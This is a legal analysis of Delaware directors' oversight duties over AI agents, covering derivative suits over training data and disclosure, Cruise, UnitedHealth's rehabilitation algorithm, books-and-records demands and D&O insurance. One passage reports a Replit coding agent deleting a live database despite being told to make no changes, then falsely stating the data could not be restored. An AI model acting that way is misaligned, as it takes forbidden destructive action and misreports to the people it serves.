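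Specific duties like these could help shareholders more than a general duty to be reasonable. Directors can honestly believe that a company's data security is reasonable, as Marriott's directors may have. They would find it much harder to misunderstand a report that the company lacks the trained person the law requires to oversee the hardship agent. The violation would also be visible before any borrower suffered. Voluntary standards, such as the US government's widely used AI Risk Management Framework, don't have this effect because a company that ignores them breaks no law.

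### Do agents become mission-critical when the business depends on them?

Delaware has no final decision on AI oversight, so several law firms reason by analogy and expect courts to treat AI much as they have treated cybersecurity. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso advise directors that their duties include monitoring how the company governs AI, particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk. Akerman lawyers writing in Law360 predict that Delaware judges will apply the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings to AI "without modification". They believe the conditions for a claim already exist at companies that use AI in regulated, revenue-generating or safety-critical work.

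A good argument supports this view. If one agent handles all of the lender's hardship requests, a single misread rule affects every borrower, and there may be no clerk left to notice the error. The lender's compliance with the law then depends on how well that agent works. The board's old reports may also stop being useful, because figures on staff training and clerks' error rates don't measure the agent's performance. A board that kept receiving only those figures could have a reporting system that no longer covered the lender's main legal risk.

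The opposing argument is that "mission critical" describes a risk, and an agent is a tool rather than a risk. The lender also depends on electricity and payroll software, but nobody expects its directors to monitor them closely. Blue Bell's mission-critical risk was contaminated food, regardless of which machine caused the contamination. The lender's is illegal treatment of borrowers, which was just as serious when clerks made the decisions. The Akerman lawyers themselves accept that Delaware law does not make directors liable for flawed technology or failed investments.

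The opposing argument seems closer to what the courts have decided, although it doesn't excuse a board from learning about its agents. The important question is which laws govern the work an agent does. A lender's hardship agent belongs on the board's agenda because it can breach the lender's most important legal obligations thousands of times. An agent that sets a retailer's prices might affect more revenue, but if it just sets them too low, the directors have probably overseen only a business loss. "Revenue-generating" is therefore too broad a test for liability, though it may be sensible advice to boards.

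The hardest case would be a lawful failure that the directors knowingly allowed. Suppose a company that stores other businesses' files lets an agent run all its servers. Engineers warn the directors twice that the agent could erase everything and that there are no backups. The directors understand the danger, order the engineers to stop reporting on it and do nothing else. The agent then erases the files, and the company collapses without breaking any statute. Chandler's "some set of facts" and Glasscock's "extreme hypothetical" might allow a claim against those directors, because they deliberately ignored a known duty to act. Under Will's wording in the B. Riley case, the oversight claim would fail because nobody broke the law. The Delaware Supreme Court has not decided which approach applies.

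## Have shareholders sued boards over harm done by AI?

Shareholders have sued boards over AI, but mostly over how companies built it or what they told investors about it. In at least six derivative suits, shareholders accuse directors and officers of letting their companies train AI models on pirated or unlicensed material. The two suits against the leaders of General Motors and UnitedHealth come closest to addressing harm by an AI system in use, but both also include complaints that aren't about AI. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided an oversight claim over AI.

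### Why Delaware still has no decision

In May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim over a failure to oversee AI risk. That still seems to be true.

The closest case in the Court of Chancery concerns UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, including AI agents. According to Law360's *UiPath Execs, Investor Clash Over Bid To Ax Derivative Suit*, the company's directors and executives asked the court in September to dismiss the case. The shareholder, Scott Rudolph, accuses them of misleading investors and trading on inside information, not of failing to supervise an AI system.

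This is partly because shareholders have mostly filed outside Delaware's own courts. Many of the AI-related derivative suits include a claim under section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which forbids misleading statements in the documents a company sends shareholders before they vote. Only federal courts can hear that claim, and they can usually decide the related state-law claims too. The first ruling on AI oversight could therefore come from a federal judge in California or Minnesota. That judge would apply Delaware law to a Delaware company, but Delaware's own courts would not have to follow the ruling.

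### Suits over training data

The earliest of the training-data suits appears to concern Adobe. In April 2026, a shareholder sued its chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, and 13 other current and former directors and officers, according to The D&O Diary. Adobe makes small language models that help people with documents on their phones. The shareholder alleges that Adobe trained them on Books3, a collection of pirated books, and that its leaders knew. Copyright holders had already sued Adobe, and the shareholder wants its leaders to repay the company for the resulting damage.

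Lawyers call this a follow-on suit, because an outsider sues the company first and a shareholder then blames the board for allowing the alleged harm. Others soon followed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026) counted the August suit over Apple as the fifth shareholder suit about copyright, after suits involving Nvidia, Microsoft and Adobe. Another, involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, came in November.

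| Company | Date and federal court | What the company allegedly did | What allegedly warned its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | April 24, 2026, Northern California | Trained language models on pirated books | They knew about the copyright violations and the risk of being sued. |
| Microsoft | June 30, 2026, Western Washington | Used copyrighted work to develop AI, and hid problems with its Copilot assistant | Copyright holders had been suing since September 2023, and the board received regular reports on AI strategy. |
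| Apple | August 14, 2026, Northern California | Trained models on pirated books, YouTube videos and people's voices | There were 19 suits against other companies and six against Apple. |
| Alphabet | November 11, 2026, Northern California | Trained models on pirated datasets, music and people's voices | Copyright holders had been suing Google since July 2023, and Google had settled earlier suits over biometric data. |

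The Nvidia suit dates from early August. An investor brought it, rather than an author or publisher (Hershberger, 2026, *Shareholder Sues Nvidia For Damaging the Company With Improper AI Training*). The investor filed in Illinois and believes Nvidia faces "potential massive liability" (Hockley, 2026, *Nvidia faces shareholder suit over AI training and ‘fraudulent scheme’*). All five suits seem to be at an early stage, with no ruling on whether they can proceed.

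The shareholder Phil Rosen brought both the Apple and Alphabet suits. In Bottini & Bottini's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), he accuses Apple's leaders of adopting "an unlawful business strategy" and following an "ask forgiveness not approval" model. This is closer to a Massey claim, that directors knowingly broke the law for profit, than to a failure-to-monitor claim. To win, Rosen would have to show that the law was clear and that the directors themselves, not only the engineers, knew what was in the training data. It is still disputed when training on copyrighted work is illegal, although downloading pirated books is harder to defend.

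Rosen also argues that the "tidal wave" of litigation against AI developers should have alerted Apple's directors, calling the suits "blazing red flags." According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, he makes the same argument against Alphabet's directors. But a suit against Microsoft or Nvidia is weaker evidence than a suit against Apple itself, because it shows only that the industry faced a legal risk, not that Apple was breaking the law. In the Dow Chemical case, the Court of Chancery thought that even bribery in another part of the same company was too remote to count as a warning.

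Timing is another problem. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) recounts Rosen's allegation that Google announced an image generator, Imagen, in May 2022 and acknowledged training it on one of the disputed datasets. The earliest copyright suit he cites against Google came in July 2023. That was too late for the directors to stop the training of the first Imagen in response, although they could have taken the suit as a warning about later models.

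The complaints also look as if lawyers wrote them from a template. The "ask forgiveness" phrase appears in the Adobe, Apple and Alphabet suits. The Adobe complaint describes the misconduct as "a violation of positive law", and the Apple complaint has an almost identical sentence with the words "a violation of privacy law". In the Apple complaint and, according to Bot Mutiny, the Alphabet one, Rosen wrongly says that Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement resolved a case brought by music publishers. The settlement was with book authors. He also blames the alleged misconduct for Tim Cook's decision to step down as Apple's chief executive, mainly because Cook announced it less than three weeks after a copyright suit.

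The claims may still be true, but Rosen describes an investigation based on public documents such as court filings, press releases and news reports, which usually reveal less about what directors knew than board minutes would.

Daily Journal's *Apple investor sues board over alleged AI piracy, stock buybacks* (2026) reports that the suit alleges the directors concealed the piracy while Apple bought back $45 billion of its own shares at inflated prices. On that theory, the company lost money by overpaying for its shares, even if no copyright holder ever wins.

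These suits are only indirectly relevant to deployers, which usually buy a model that someone else has trained. But The D&O Diary expects shareholders to bring follow-on suits over other AI litigation, including privacy and discrimination cases. For example, if the job applicants suing Workday over its screening software won a large award, a shareholder could try to make Workday's directors reimburse the company.

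### Suits over disclosure

Most AI-related suits against directors and officers concern what their companies told investors. The D&O Diary's annual review (2026) found that AI washing was still the most common allegation. Other suits alleged that companies played down the threat AI posed to their business, as in those against Intuit and ZoomInfo, or were not open about how much they were spending on AI, as in those against Microsoft, Wix and Rackspace. The review has no category for claims that a board failed to supervise an AI system in use.

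Even a suit about a faulty product can become a suit about disclosure. DoubleVerify checks whether online advertisements reach real people and sells an AI service that helps advertisers place them. In December 2025, a shareholder filed a derivative suit in federal court in New York, alleging that DoubleVerify's technology could not reliably distinguish people from bots and that the company had billed customers for advertisements shown to bots. A research firm had published similar findings that March.

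Systematic overbilling might well break the law, so a board could have faced an oversight claim over it. But as The D&O Diary describes the complaint, the shareholder focused on DoubleVerify's failure to tell investors that customers were moving to closed platforms such as Meta and Amazon, where its tools were less useful and its competitors were better placed to use AI. The shareholder accused the directors and officers of breaching their duties by allowing misleading statements, and repeated much of an earlier securities suit. The court does not appear to have ruled on the derivative suit.

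### Cruise's robotaxis

A robotaxi fits the definition of an AI agent well, because it drives to a destination without a person approving each turn. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging.

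A shareholder brought a derivative suit against GM's directors and executives in January 2024. *GM Execs Hid Driverless Tech And Airbag Concerns, Suit Says* (Price, 2024) reports that the shareholder alleged they had played down safety concerns about Cruise and misrepresented the safety of GM's airbags, harming the share price and putting the company in legal jeopardy. The case is the clearest example of a suit against directors over a physical agent, but it is largely about what they told investors, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the directors failed in their oversight.

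Investors also brought a securities suit. In February 2026 Judge Shalina Kumar released GM, its chief executive Mary Barra and two other current or former GM executives from it. According to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026), the investors had adequately alleged some misstatements about whether Cruise could run a fully driverless business without more research, but Cruise's former chief had made them, rather than GM or its executives.

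An oversight claim would not depend on who made the statements. GM's directors could still be liable if they had ignored clear evidence that Cruise was breaking the law, because the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim over AmerisourceBergen's subsidiary. Cruise did break the law by giving federal regulators a false report about the crash, which it admitted in November 2024 when it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

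But that fine was tiny compared with what GM lost on Cruise. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the business by the following month, when it stopped funding the robotaxi service. Under the *Citigroup* ruling, a failed investment is a business risk that directors are free to take. A shareholder would therefore struggle to make them repay most of the money, even with proof that they had ignored warnings about the false report.

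### UnitedHealth's rehabilitation algorithm

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is a Delaware corporation. According to Becker's *Investors renew fight against UnitedHealth, claiming $237M in insider stock sales*, the first version of the derivative suit against its leaders, from July 2024, centred on a "firewall" meant to limit how the company's subsidiaries shared customers' sensitive data, and did not concern AI.

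On August 7, 2026, a Swedish asset manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund filed a much broader complaint in federal court in Minnesota. In Cohen Milstein's *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), the two shareholders allege Medicare fraud, insider trading and careless data security at UnitedHealth. They also allege that the company used an algorithm to cut off rehabilitation for elderly and disabled patients.

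The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation. UnitedHealth has publicly described it as only a "guidepost" for staff. The shareholders, relying on an investigation by the health news outlet STAT News, allege that managers told employees to follow it precisely and end payment on the date it predicted. They also allege that the company aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that employees who missed their targets risked losing their jobs.

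This software makes a prediction and leaves a person to act on it, so it is not an AI agent in the usual sense. But if the allegations are true, that person had little freedom to disagree, and the result was much the same as if the software had stopped the payments itself. A company would be in a similar position if it had a person review its AI agent's decisions but punished the reviewer for overruling them.

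The shareholders cite a June 2026 report by federal health inspectors on UnitedHealth's refusals to approve care after a hospital stay. The report found that members who appealed won 99.7% of the time, and the shareholders argue that the company was betting that most people would never appeal. Few members appealed, and those who did may have had the strongest cases, so the figure does not show what share of all the refusals were wrong.

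The alleged warnings are much more specific than those in the training-data suits. STAT News published its findings in November 2023, and patients sued over the algorithm the same day. In October 2024, staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that in 2022 UnitedHealth had denied requests for care after a hospital stay at about three times its overall denial rate. The next month, ProPublica reported that UnitedHealth was still using an algorithm to assess mental health coverage in some states, after three other states had penalised it for doing so.

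It is harder to tell what the directors thought of these reports, because redactions cover most of what the shareholders quote from the board records they obtained before suing. One visible passage summarises the misconduct that regular board reports allegedly revealed. It mentions Medicare billing, competition law and data privacy, but not the algorithm. The shareholders also allege, in general terms, that press investigations and government findings reached the board "in real time" and that the board did nothing.

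The shareholders also need a violation of positive law. In 2025 a federal court let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. That ruling helps the shareholders less than the patients, because breaching a contract does not violate a statute. In the Marriott case, the Court of Chancery gave no weight to a security standard that bound the company only by contract. A Medicare rule that required UnitedHealth to cover the care would be a much better basis for an oversight claim.

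UnitedHealth has not yet lost much money over the algorithm itself. In August 2026 it was still asking to add a new defence in the patients' suit. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients objected that the request was over a year late and restated their theory that the unlawful denials made them overpay for insurance. By contrast, Claims Journal (2026) reports that UnitedHealth estimated the cost of changes to its Medicare payments at about $11 billion over three years. If the derivative suit succeeds or leads to a large settlement, Medicare billing will probably be the main reason.

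*UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth has taken about two dozen actions after reviews it sponsored found problems. The directors can point to these actions, and Delaware judges have given directors credit for such efforts. The timing matters, though, because the shareholders say the board ignored these problems for years. The law firm Cohen Milstein's case page, *UnitedHealth Group Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, lists the suit as current. A ruling could address whether directors must respond to reports of a harmful algorithm, but a judge could also decide the case entirely on the other allegations.

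### When a securities suit is easier

Shareholders of CVS Health, another health company, instead brought a proposed class action in New York, alleging that the company concealed how much of its profit depended on its use of AI. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let the investors proceed with claims over what the judge called "actionable half-truths" about the effects of that use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*.

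Investors who bring a securities suit must prove that whoever misled them did so knowingly or recklessly, but they do not have to prove that the board acted in bad faith or is unfit to decide whether the company should sue. An investor who learns that a company's profits came from an unreliable AI agent may therefore find a securities suit easier to bring than an oversight claim, if the company said something misleading about the agent.

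In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue for pure silence under the part of the main securities-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A company could be liable for a half-truth if it promotes its agents but leaves out their failures. It would be much safer if it never mentioned the agents at all.

Investors who bring securities suits usually sue the company and the executives who spoke for it, not the outside directors who were supposed to oversee the agent. If the investors win or settle, much of the money may come from the company, and so indirectly from its current shareholders.

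### Why well-known AI failures have not led to more suits

Several AI failures have received wide publicity without producing a known suit against directors.

| Incident | The AI's role | Loss | Suit against directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, ruling in 2024 | A chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a discount. | About C$812 | None known |
| Replit, July 2025 | A coding agent deleted a customer's live database. | Small, because the customer recovered the data | None known |
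| Cruise, October 2023 | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. | Serious injury, a fine and the suspension of driverless service | A derivative suit over GM in January 2024 |
| Binance, October 2026 | Hackers hijacked an AI tool during a theft. | About $6.3 billion | None known by early December 2026 |

The Air Canada case is famous because the airline tried to blame its chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including fees, which is too little for a shareholder to spend years in court recovering for the company. If the same advice had cost the airline C$812 for each of 100,000 customers, it would have lost about C$81 million, and a shareholder suit would have been more plausible.

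Replit sells an AI agent that writes software. The investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application when the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. Its messages wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated test databases from live ones. Replit had no public shareholders who might sue, the loss was small and reversible, and deleting the records broke no obvious law.

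The Binance theft was easily large enough. The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reported that the FBI blamed North Korea for it. Binance's own investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools (Futurism, 2026). The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that the hijacked tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

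Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange with no publicly traded shares, so it lacks the thousands of outside investors among whom a plaintiff is usually found. Like Marriott and SolarWinds, it was also the victim of a crime, so a shareholder would have to find a law that Binance itself had broken. It is also early for a suit, as the theft was only about five weeks old at the start of December, and the first derivative suit over Cruise came nearly four months after the crash.

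Shareholders would find it much easier to sue the hypothetical lender's board, because the company is publicly held and its agent's violations of the law were expensive. UnitedHealth shares some of these features, which may explain why its algorithm appears in a derivative suit while far more dramatic failures do not.

Another lender with the same problem might never attract a suit, because shareholders can only act on failures they hear about. A company has no general duty to announce that an agent has made mistakes, and it may not notice them. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems are often black boxes, so a company may struggle to see how they reach decisions. In the suits over training data and UnitedHealth, a journalist, a regulator or an injured outsider had usually exposed the problem before a shareholder blamed the board.

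## How would a claim over an AI agent proceed, and who would pay?

A shareholder would usually begin by asking for the board's papers, and a court would rely largely on those papers to decide whether the claim could proceed. If it did, the two sides would probably settle and the directors' insurers would pay. Outside directors, who do not work for the company, rarely pay anything themselves.

### An invented insurer

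In a hypothetical case, a publicly held Delaware corporation sells home insurance and lets an AI agent decide claims for storm damage. The agent misreads an exclusion for old roofs and wrongly denies 12,000 claims over nine months. State law requires insurers to investigate claims properly before refusing them, so the company has broken the law. It pays $200 million: $130 million to policyholders, $45 million in fines and $25 million in legal fees.

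The company has ten directors, including the chief executive. In one scenario, their minutes never mention the agent (the "silent board"). In the other, they received a report on it every quarter (the "informed board"). The first report showed that staff had reversed 10% of the denials that customers challenged, and by the third report the figure was 40%. The same lawsuit would proceed very differently against the two boards.

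### Asking for the board's papers

A pension fund that owns shares in the insurer hears about the fines and demands to inspect the insurer's books and records. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, the fund must make the demand in writing and under oath, state a proper purpose and describe the records it wants. If the insurer refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, the fund can sue for the records.

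At this stage, the fund needs only a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (2026). A regulator's fine for illegal denials would easily be enough. Even before a fine, a careful newspaper investigation of the agent might be enough. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court let Paramount shareholders rely on sufficiently reliable hearsay.

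Shareholders demand company records first because they need detailed facts about the board before a court will allow them discovery. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) uses the first Boeing case to show how much a records demand can contribute.

The fund's main difficulty would be the limited kinds of records it could get. Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which the governor signed in March 2025, limits "books and records" to nine categories. The most useful for an oversight claim are board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their "functional equivalents", but only as far as the shareholder's purpose requires, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery interprets Senate Bill 21’s amended books and records*.

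Anything else requires a "compelling need", as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Dayforce*. The shareholder must also meet a demanding standard of proof to show that the investigation depends on those particular records. Even before the law changed in 2025, emails were "the exception and not the rule", as Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) puts it. But judges sometimes ordered companies to produce them when the minutes left out an important discussion.

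In *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (2025), the first decision to interpret the new rules, the Delaware Court of Chancery gave a shareholder nearly everything he wanted. That outcome is a poor guide to what the invented fund could expect, because Unation, an events company, never appeared through a lawyer and lost by default, so the court accepted the shareholder's version of the facts. The court's definitions matter more than the outcome. A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* reports that the court read "compelling need" as covering records that are pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and unavailable from the formal materials.

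Dayforce, a payroll software company, did contest its case. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo had agreed to buy it for about $12.3 billion. Dayforce told shareholders that none of its executives had discussed jobs with the buyer before signing the deal, but its chief executive announced soon afterwards, "I'm going nowhere." Shareholders suspected he had arranged to stay, so they asked for informal messages about this. They also asked for emails and notes about three board meetings at which the directors had met privately without keeping separate minutes.

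In August 2026 a magistrate agreed that the shareholders had good reason to investigate but refused both requests. The shareholders had not shown that the messages were the only meaningful source of the information, and missing minutes did not prove that other records existed. Older rulings ordering companies to hand over emails did not override the new statute. But the magistrate ordered Dayforce to produce financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings. The shareholders had made their first demand more than ten months earlier.

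A constitutional challenge to Senate Bill 21 reached the Delaware Supreme Court in 2025, but the magistrate in the Unation case explained that it targeted parts of the law other than the new inspection rules. The Dayforce ruling applied those rules in full.

If the insurer's board never discussed the agent at its meetings, the fund will receive nine months of minutes that do not mention it. The fund probably couldn't get the directors' emails to find out whether they had discussed the agent informally. That may not matter much, because the lack of any mention in the minutes is itself evidence that the board had no system for learning about the agent.

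If the insurer has an informed board, the fund will ask for the quarterly reports. The insurer could object that the statute covers materials connected with "actions taken", and that the directors only read the reports. Accepting that objection would be odd in an oversight case, where the complaint is often that the board took no action. In Dayforce, the magistrate applied the stricter test and ordered production of the forecasts because the board had seen them, which suggests that the fund would still get the reports.

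### Would agent logs and chat messages be reachable?

The fund probably could not get the agent's logs before filing suit. The logs record what the agent read, what it decided and which tools it used, and they do not fit any of the nine categories. To get them, the fund would have to identify specific logs and prove that it could not investigate the board without them. The insurer would reply that the board's own papers show what the directors knew. Neither the Dayforce nor the Unation ruling deals with AI logs, but the magistrate's reasoning in Dayforce favours the company.

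The same obstacle applies to internal chat messages. A message from the head of claims telling an engineer to keep the reversal rate from the board would be extremely valuable to the fund, but it is an informal record between managers. The new law may protect officers more than directors, because the best evidence against an officer is less likely to be in the board's papers.

There are exceptions. If a quarterly report includes an extract from the logs, the extract is part of the board's materials. If the directors approved the agent in a group chat and kept no minutes or other formal record, the chat might count as the functional equivalent of minutes. Information can also come out through a whistleblower or a suit by policyholders.

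If the fund's suit survives a motion to dismiss, the fund can request logs and messages in discovery, broadly as long as they are relevant. By then the logs may be two or three years old. An insurer that normally deletes logs after 90 days must stop once it reasonably expects a suit, and a court can penalise it if it doesn't. Even if the logs are kept, they would not show on their own what the directors knew.

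### Could the board fairly decide whether to sue?

The fund now files a derivative suit in the Court of Chancery and must show demand futility, meaning that the board could not fairly decide whether to pursue the claim. The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a case about a plan to issue new Facebook shares. A judge asks three questions about each director:

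1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the directors (at least five of the insurer's ten), the fund can proceed without asking the board's permission.

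The chief executive might count if the agent's denials raised a large bonus. A director who earns most of her income from consulting work the chief executive gives her might count too. The fund needs three more directors, and the second question is its best chance of finding them. *Zuckerberg* also confirmed that a claim for carelessness does not help if an exculpation clause would defeat it, so the fund needs detailed facts that point to bad faith.

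Handling claims lawfully is central to an insurer's business, and nothing in the silent board's minutes suggests that the directors tried to learn whether the agent was doing so. A judge could infer that every director who served during those nine months faces a substantial likelihood of liability. The company might answer that the board received other reports on legal compliance. That answer could be enough if those reports covered claims handling in general, as General Motors's reports had covered product quality.

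The informed board would probably defeat a reporting-system claim, and it could also use its own papers as a defence. Senate Bill 21 lets a company produce records on the condition that they become part of any later complaint, so a judge can read a whole report and not only the sentence the shareholder quotes. In the 2026 Boeing case, the directors filed well over 100 exhibits with their motion, and Zurn used them to check whether the shareholders had described the board's records accurately.

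The third quarterly report would still put the directors at risk. If they asked why the reversal rate had risen to 40% and made the head of claims produce a plan, the suit would probably fail. If they accepted the report without asking about the rate and the agent ran for another three months, the fund would have a decent red-flag claim against everyone who read it.

The timing of the suit can protect either board, because the court generally considers the directors in office when the fund sues. If six of the ten joined after the insurer switched off the agent, those six are unlikely to face liability for its errors, and the suit could fail however badly their predecessors behaved. The fund could then ask the new board to sue, but courts usually respect an independent board's decision not to.

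### The special litigation committee

If the judge allows the suit against the silent board to proceed, the insurer can still take control of it by appointing a special litigation committee of independent directors to investigate the claim. Since *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a committee that wants to end such a suit has had to show that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then also apply his or her own business judgement.

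A committee can see whatever the company has, including the logs and messages that the fund could not get, so it could end up knowing much more about the agent than the shareholder who sued. The silent board would struggle to staff a committee because every director who served at the time is under suspicion, and it would probably have to recruit new directors. The informed board would be more likely to have won dismissal already. If not, its committee could point to the reports and to any questions the directors had asked about them.

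Committees don't always side with their fellow directors. Blue Bell's committee investigated for five years, according to Cook's December 2025 ruling. In 2023, the court made the company a plaintiff at its request, and the committee later handed the case back to Marchand's estate. Frank Favia, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told Bloomberg Law that this strengthened the shareholder's position, because directors normally have the company on their side. At the pet supplies retailer Chewy, a committee found potentially valuable claims over a transaction with a private equity firm and chose to settle for $29.5 million, according to Law360's *Chancery OKs $29.5M Settlement In Chewy Shareholder Suit*.

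### What companies have recovered

Most oversight suits that survive this far end in a settlement. Boeing's settled quickly. After Zurn refused to dismiss the first case in September 2021, the parties went to mediation that month and the next. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) quotes the agreement, which made the insurers responsible for the whole sum, less the shareholders' legal fees, and provided that neither Boeing nor the directors "shall have any obligation to pay".

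Shareholders sued Meta's directors in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. They accused the directors of letting Facebook repeatedly violate users' privacy. They also alleged that the board had agreed to a $5 billion government fine partly to protect Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability. The case went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified.

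The parties did not reveal the amount until November 2025, when court filings showed it was $190 million. The money came from D&O insurance, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, which put the shareholders' original claim at $8 billion. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) says the claim was for at least $7 billion. On either figure, the company recovered less than 3% of what the shareholders sought. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported in April that the court had approved the deal and confirmed that insurers would pay.

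The company receives only part of that money. The shareholders' lawyers in the Meta case planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses, which could have left Meta with as little as $128 million. Meta's board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. AmerisourceBergen, now Cencora, settled its oversight suit for $111 million.

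The $60 million Blue Bell settlement of 2020 is quite different, although reports often mention it alongside these. It ended a related suit by investors in the partnership that ran the ice cream business. Pusey (2020), in *Blue Bell Settles Investor Lawsuit for $60M*, explains that it cancelled a $45.2 million loan to the partnership and paid $15 million in cash to investors who were not involved in running the company. According to Cook's ruling, Blue Bell's parent company funded the settlement and received no money from it. Jack Marchand had sued the directors on the parent's behalf. The settlement left the parent worse off, and Marchand's case continued.

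The invented insurer could not expect to recover its $200 million. The directors would argue that most of the $130 million it paid to policyholders was not a loss, because the insurer owed that money as soon as the storms damaged the roofs. If the court agreed, the claim would shrink to little more than the $70 million in fines and legal fees. The directors would also argue that no oversight system could have caught the error in its first weeks.

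The earlier settlements give a very rough idea of how much the company might recover. Meta recovered about 4% of the government fine at the centre of its case. Boeing recovered roughly a tenth of the penalty and compensation it had agreed in 2021 to pay the Justice Department and others. The same proportions of $200 million would be about $8 million to $20 million, before the fund's lawyers took their share. The real figure could well be higher, because a smaller loss is more likely to fall within the company's insurance limits.

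### Who pays the directors' bills

Companies usually promise to indemnify their directors, which means covering their legal costs and liabilities. In a derivative suit, section 145(b) of Delaware's corporation law allows the company to cover only the legal expenses. The settlement in such a suit goes to the company, so if the company also paid it for the directors, it would be paying itself and losing the lawyers' share.

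Even indemnification for expenses requires that the directors acted in good faith. An oversight judgment against them is a finding that they did not, and Deeken (2024) warns in *Blue Bell Meltdown Serves Up a Double Dip of Danger for Directors* that it could leave them with neither indemnification nor insurance.

| Cost to the directors | Can the company pay? | Would D and O insurance normally pay? |
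|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, while the suit continues | Yes, if the directors promise to repay the money should they turn out not to qualify | Yes, but this usually leaves less for a settlement |
| A settlement | No | Yes |
| A judgment for bad faith | No | It depends on the policy's exclusions |

Delaware lets companies buy insurance for liabilities that they could not lawfully indemnify. Side A of a directors and officers (D&O) policy provides this coverage. It pays individual directors and officers when the company cannot or does not indemnify them, and it covers derivative settlements. Side B reimburses the company for indemnifying them, and Side C covers the company itself, mostly against securities suits.

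Some companies buy a separate Side A policy that only the directors and officers can use, and which may pay if the main insurer wrongly refuses. *Historic Boeing Derivative Settlement Funded By D&O Insurers* (Bracken, Fehling and Itkin, 2021) uses the Boeing settlement to recommend this kind of cover.

Conduct exclusions in D and O policies typically remove cover for deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit. Deeken notes that a policy may also exclude disloyalty or bad faith, which is what an oversight claim alleges. But conduct exclusions commonly apply only after a court's final judgment, which a settlement avoids. Delaware law also favours policyholders. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that a company may insure its directors even against liability for fraud. PropertyCasualty360's *Key lawsuits, claims trends and expected changes impacting D&O coverage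 in 2026* (2026) describes Delaware courts as still reading exclusions narrowly.

These rules give everyone in the insurer's case a reason to settle before judgment. The directors would keep their cover, and the fund would collect from their insurance company instead of from ten people's personal assets. That company might prefer to fight a weak claim, but each month of defence costs it money. Many policies exclude claims that a company brings against its own directors, though they usually make an exception for shareholders' derivative suits. A special litigation committee could therefore complicate a settlement if it took over the suit.

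### How often directors pay, and why Blue Bell's leaders went to trial

The best-known study of the question is *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner. It found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal fees from their own pockets. The cases included securities suits against directors of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed after huge accounting frauds. Those directors paid about $13 million and $25 million respectively to settle.

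Directors usually had to pay personally only when the company was insolvent, its insurance was too small and the case against them was strong. The study predates the recent growth in oversight suits, so the risk could have risen since. The Boeing and Meta settlements suggest that insurers still pay even very large claims.

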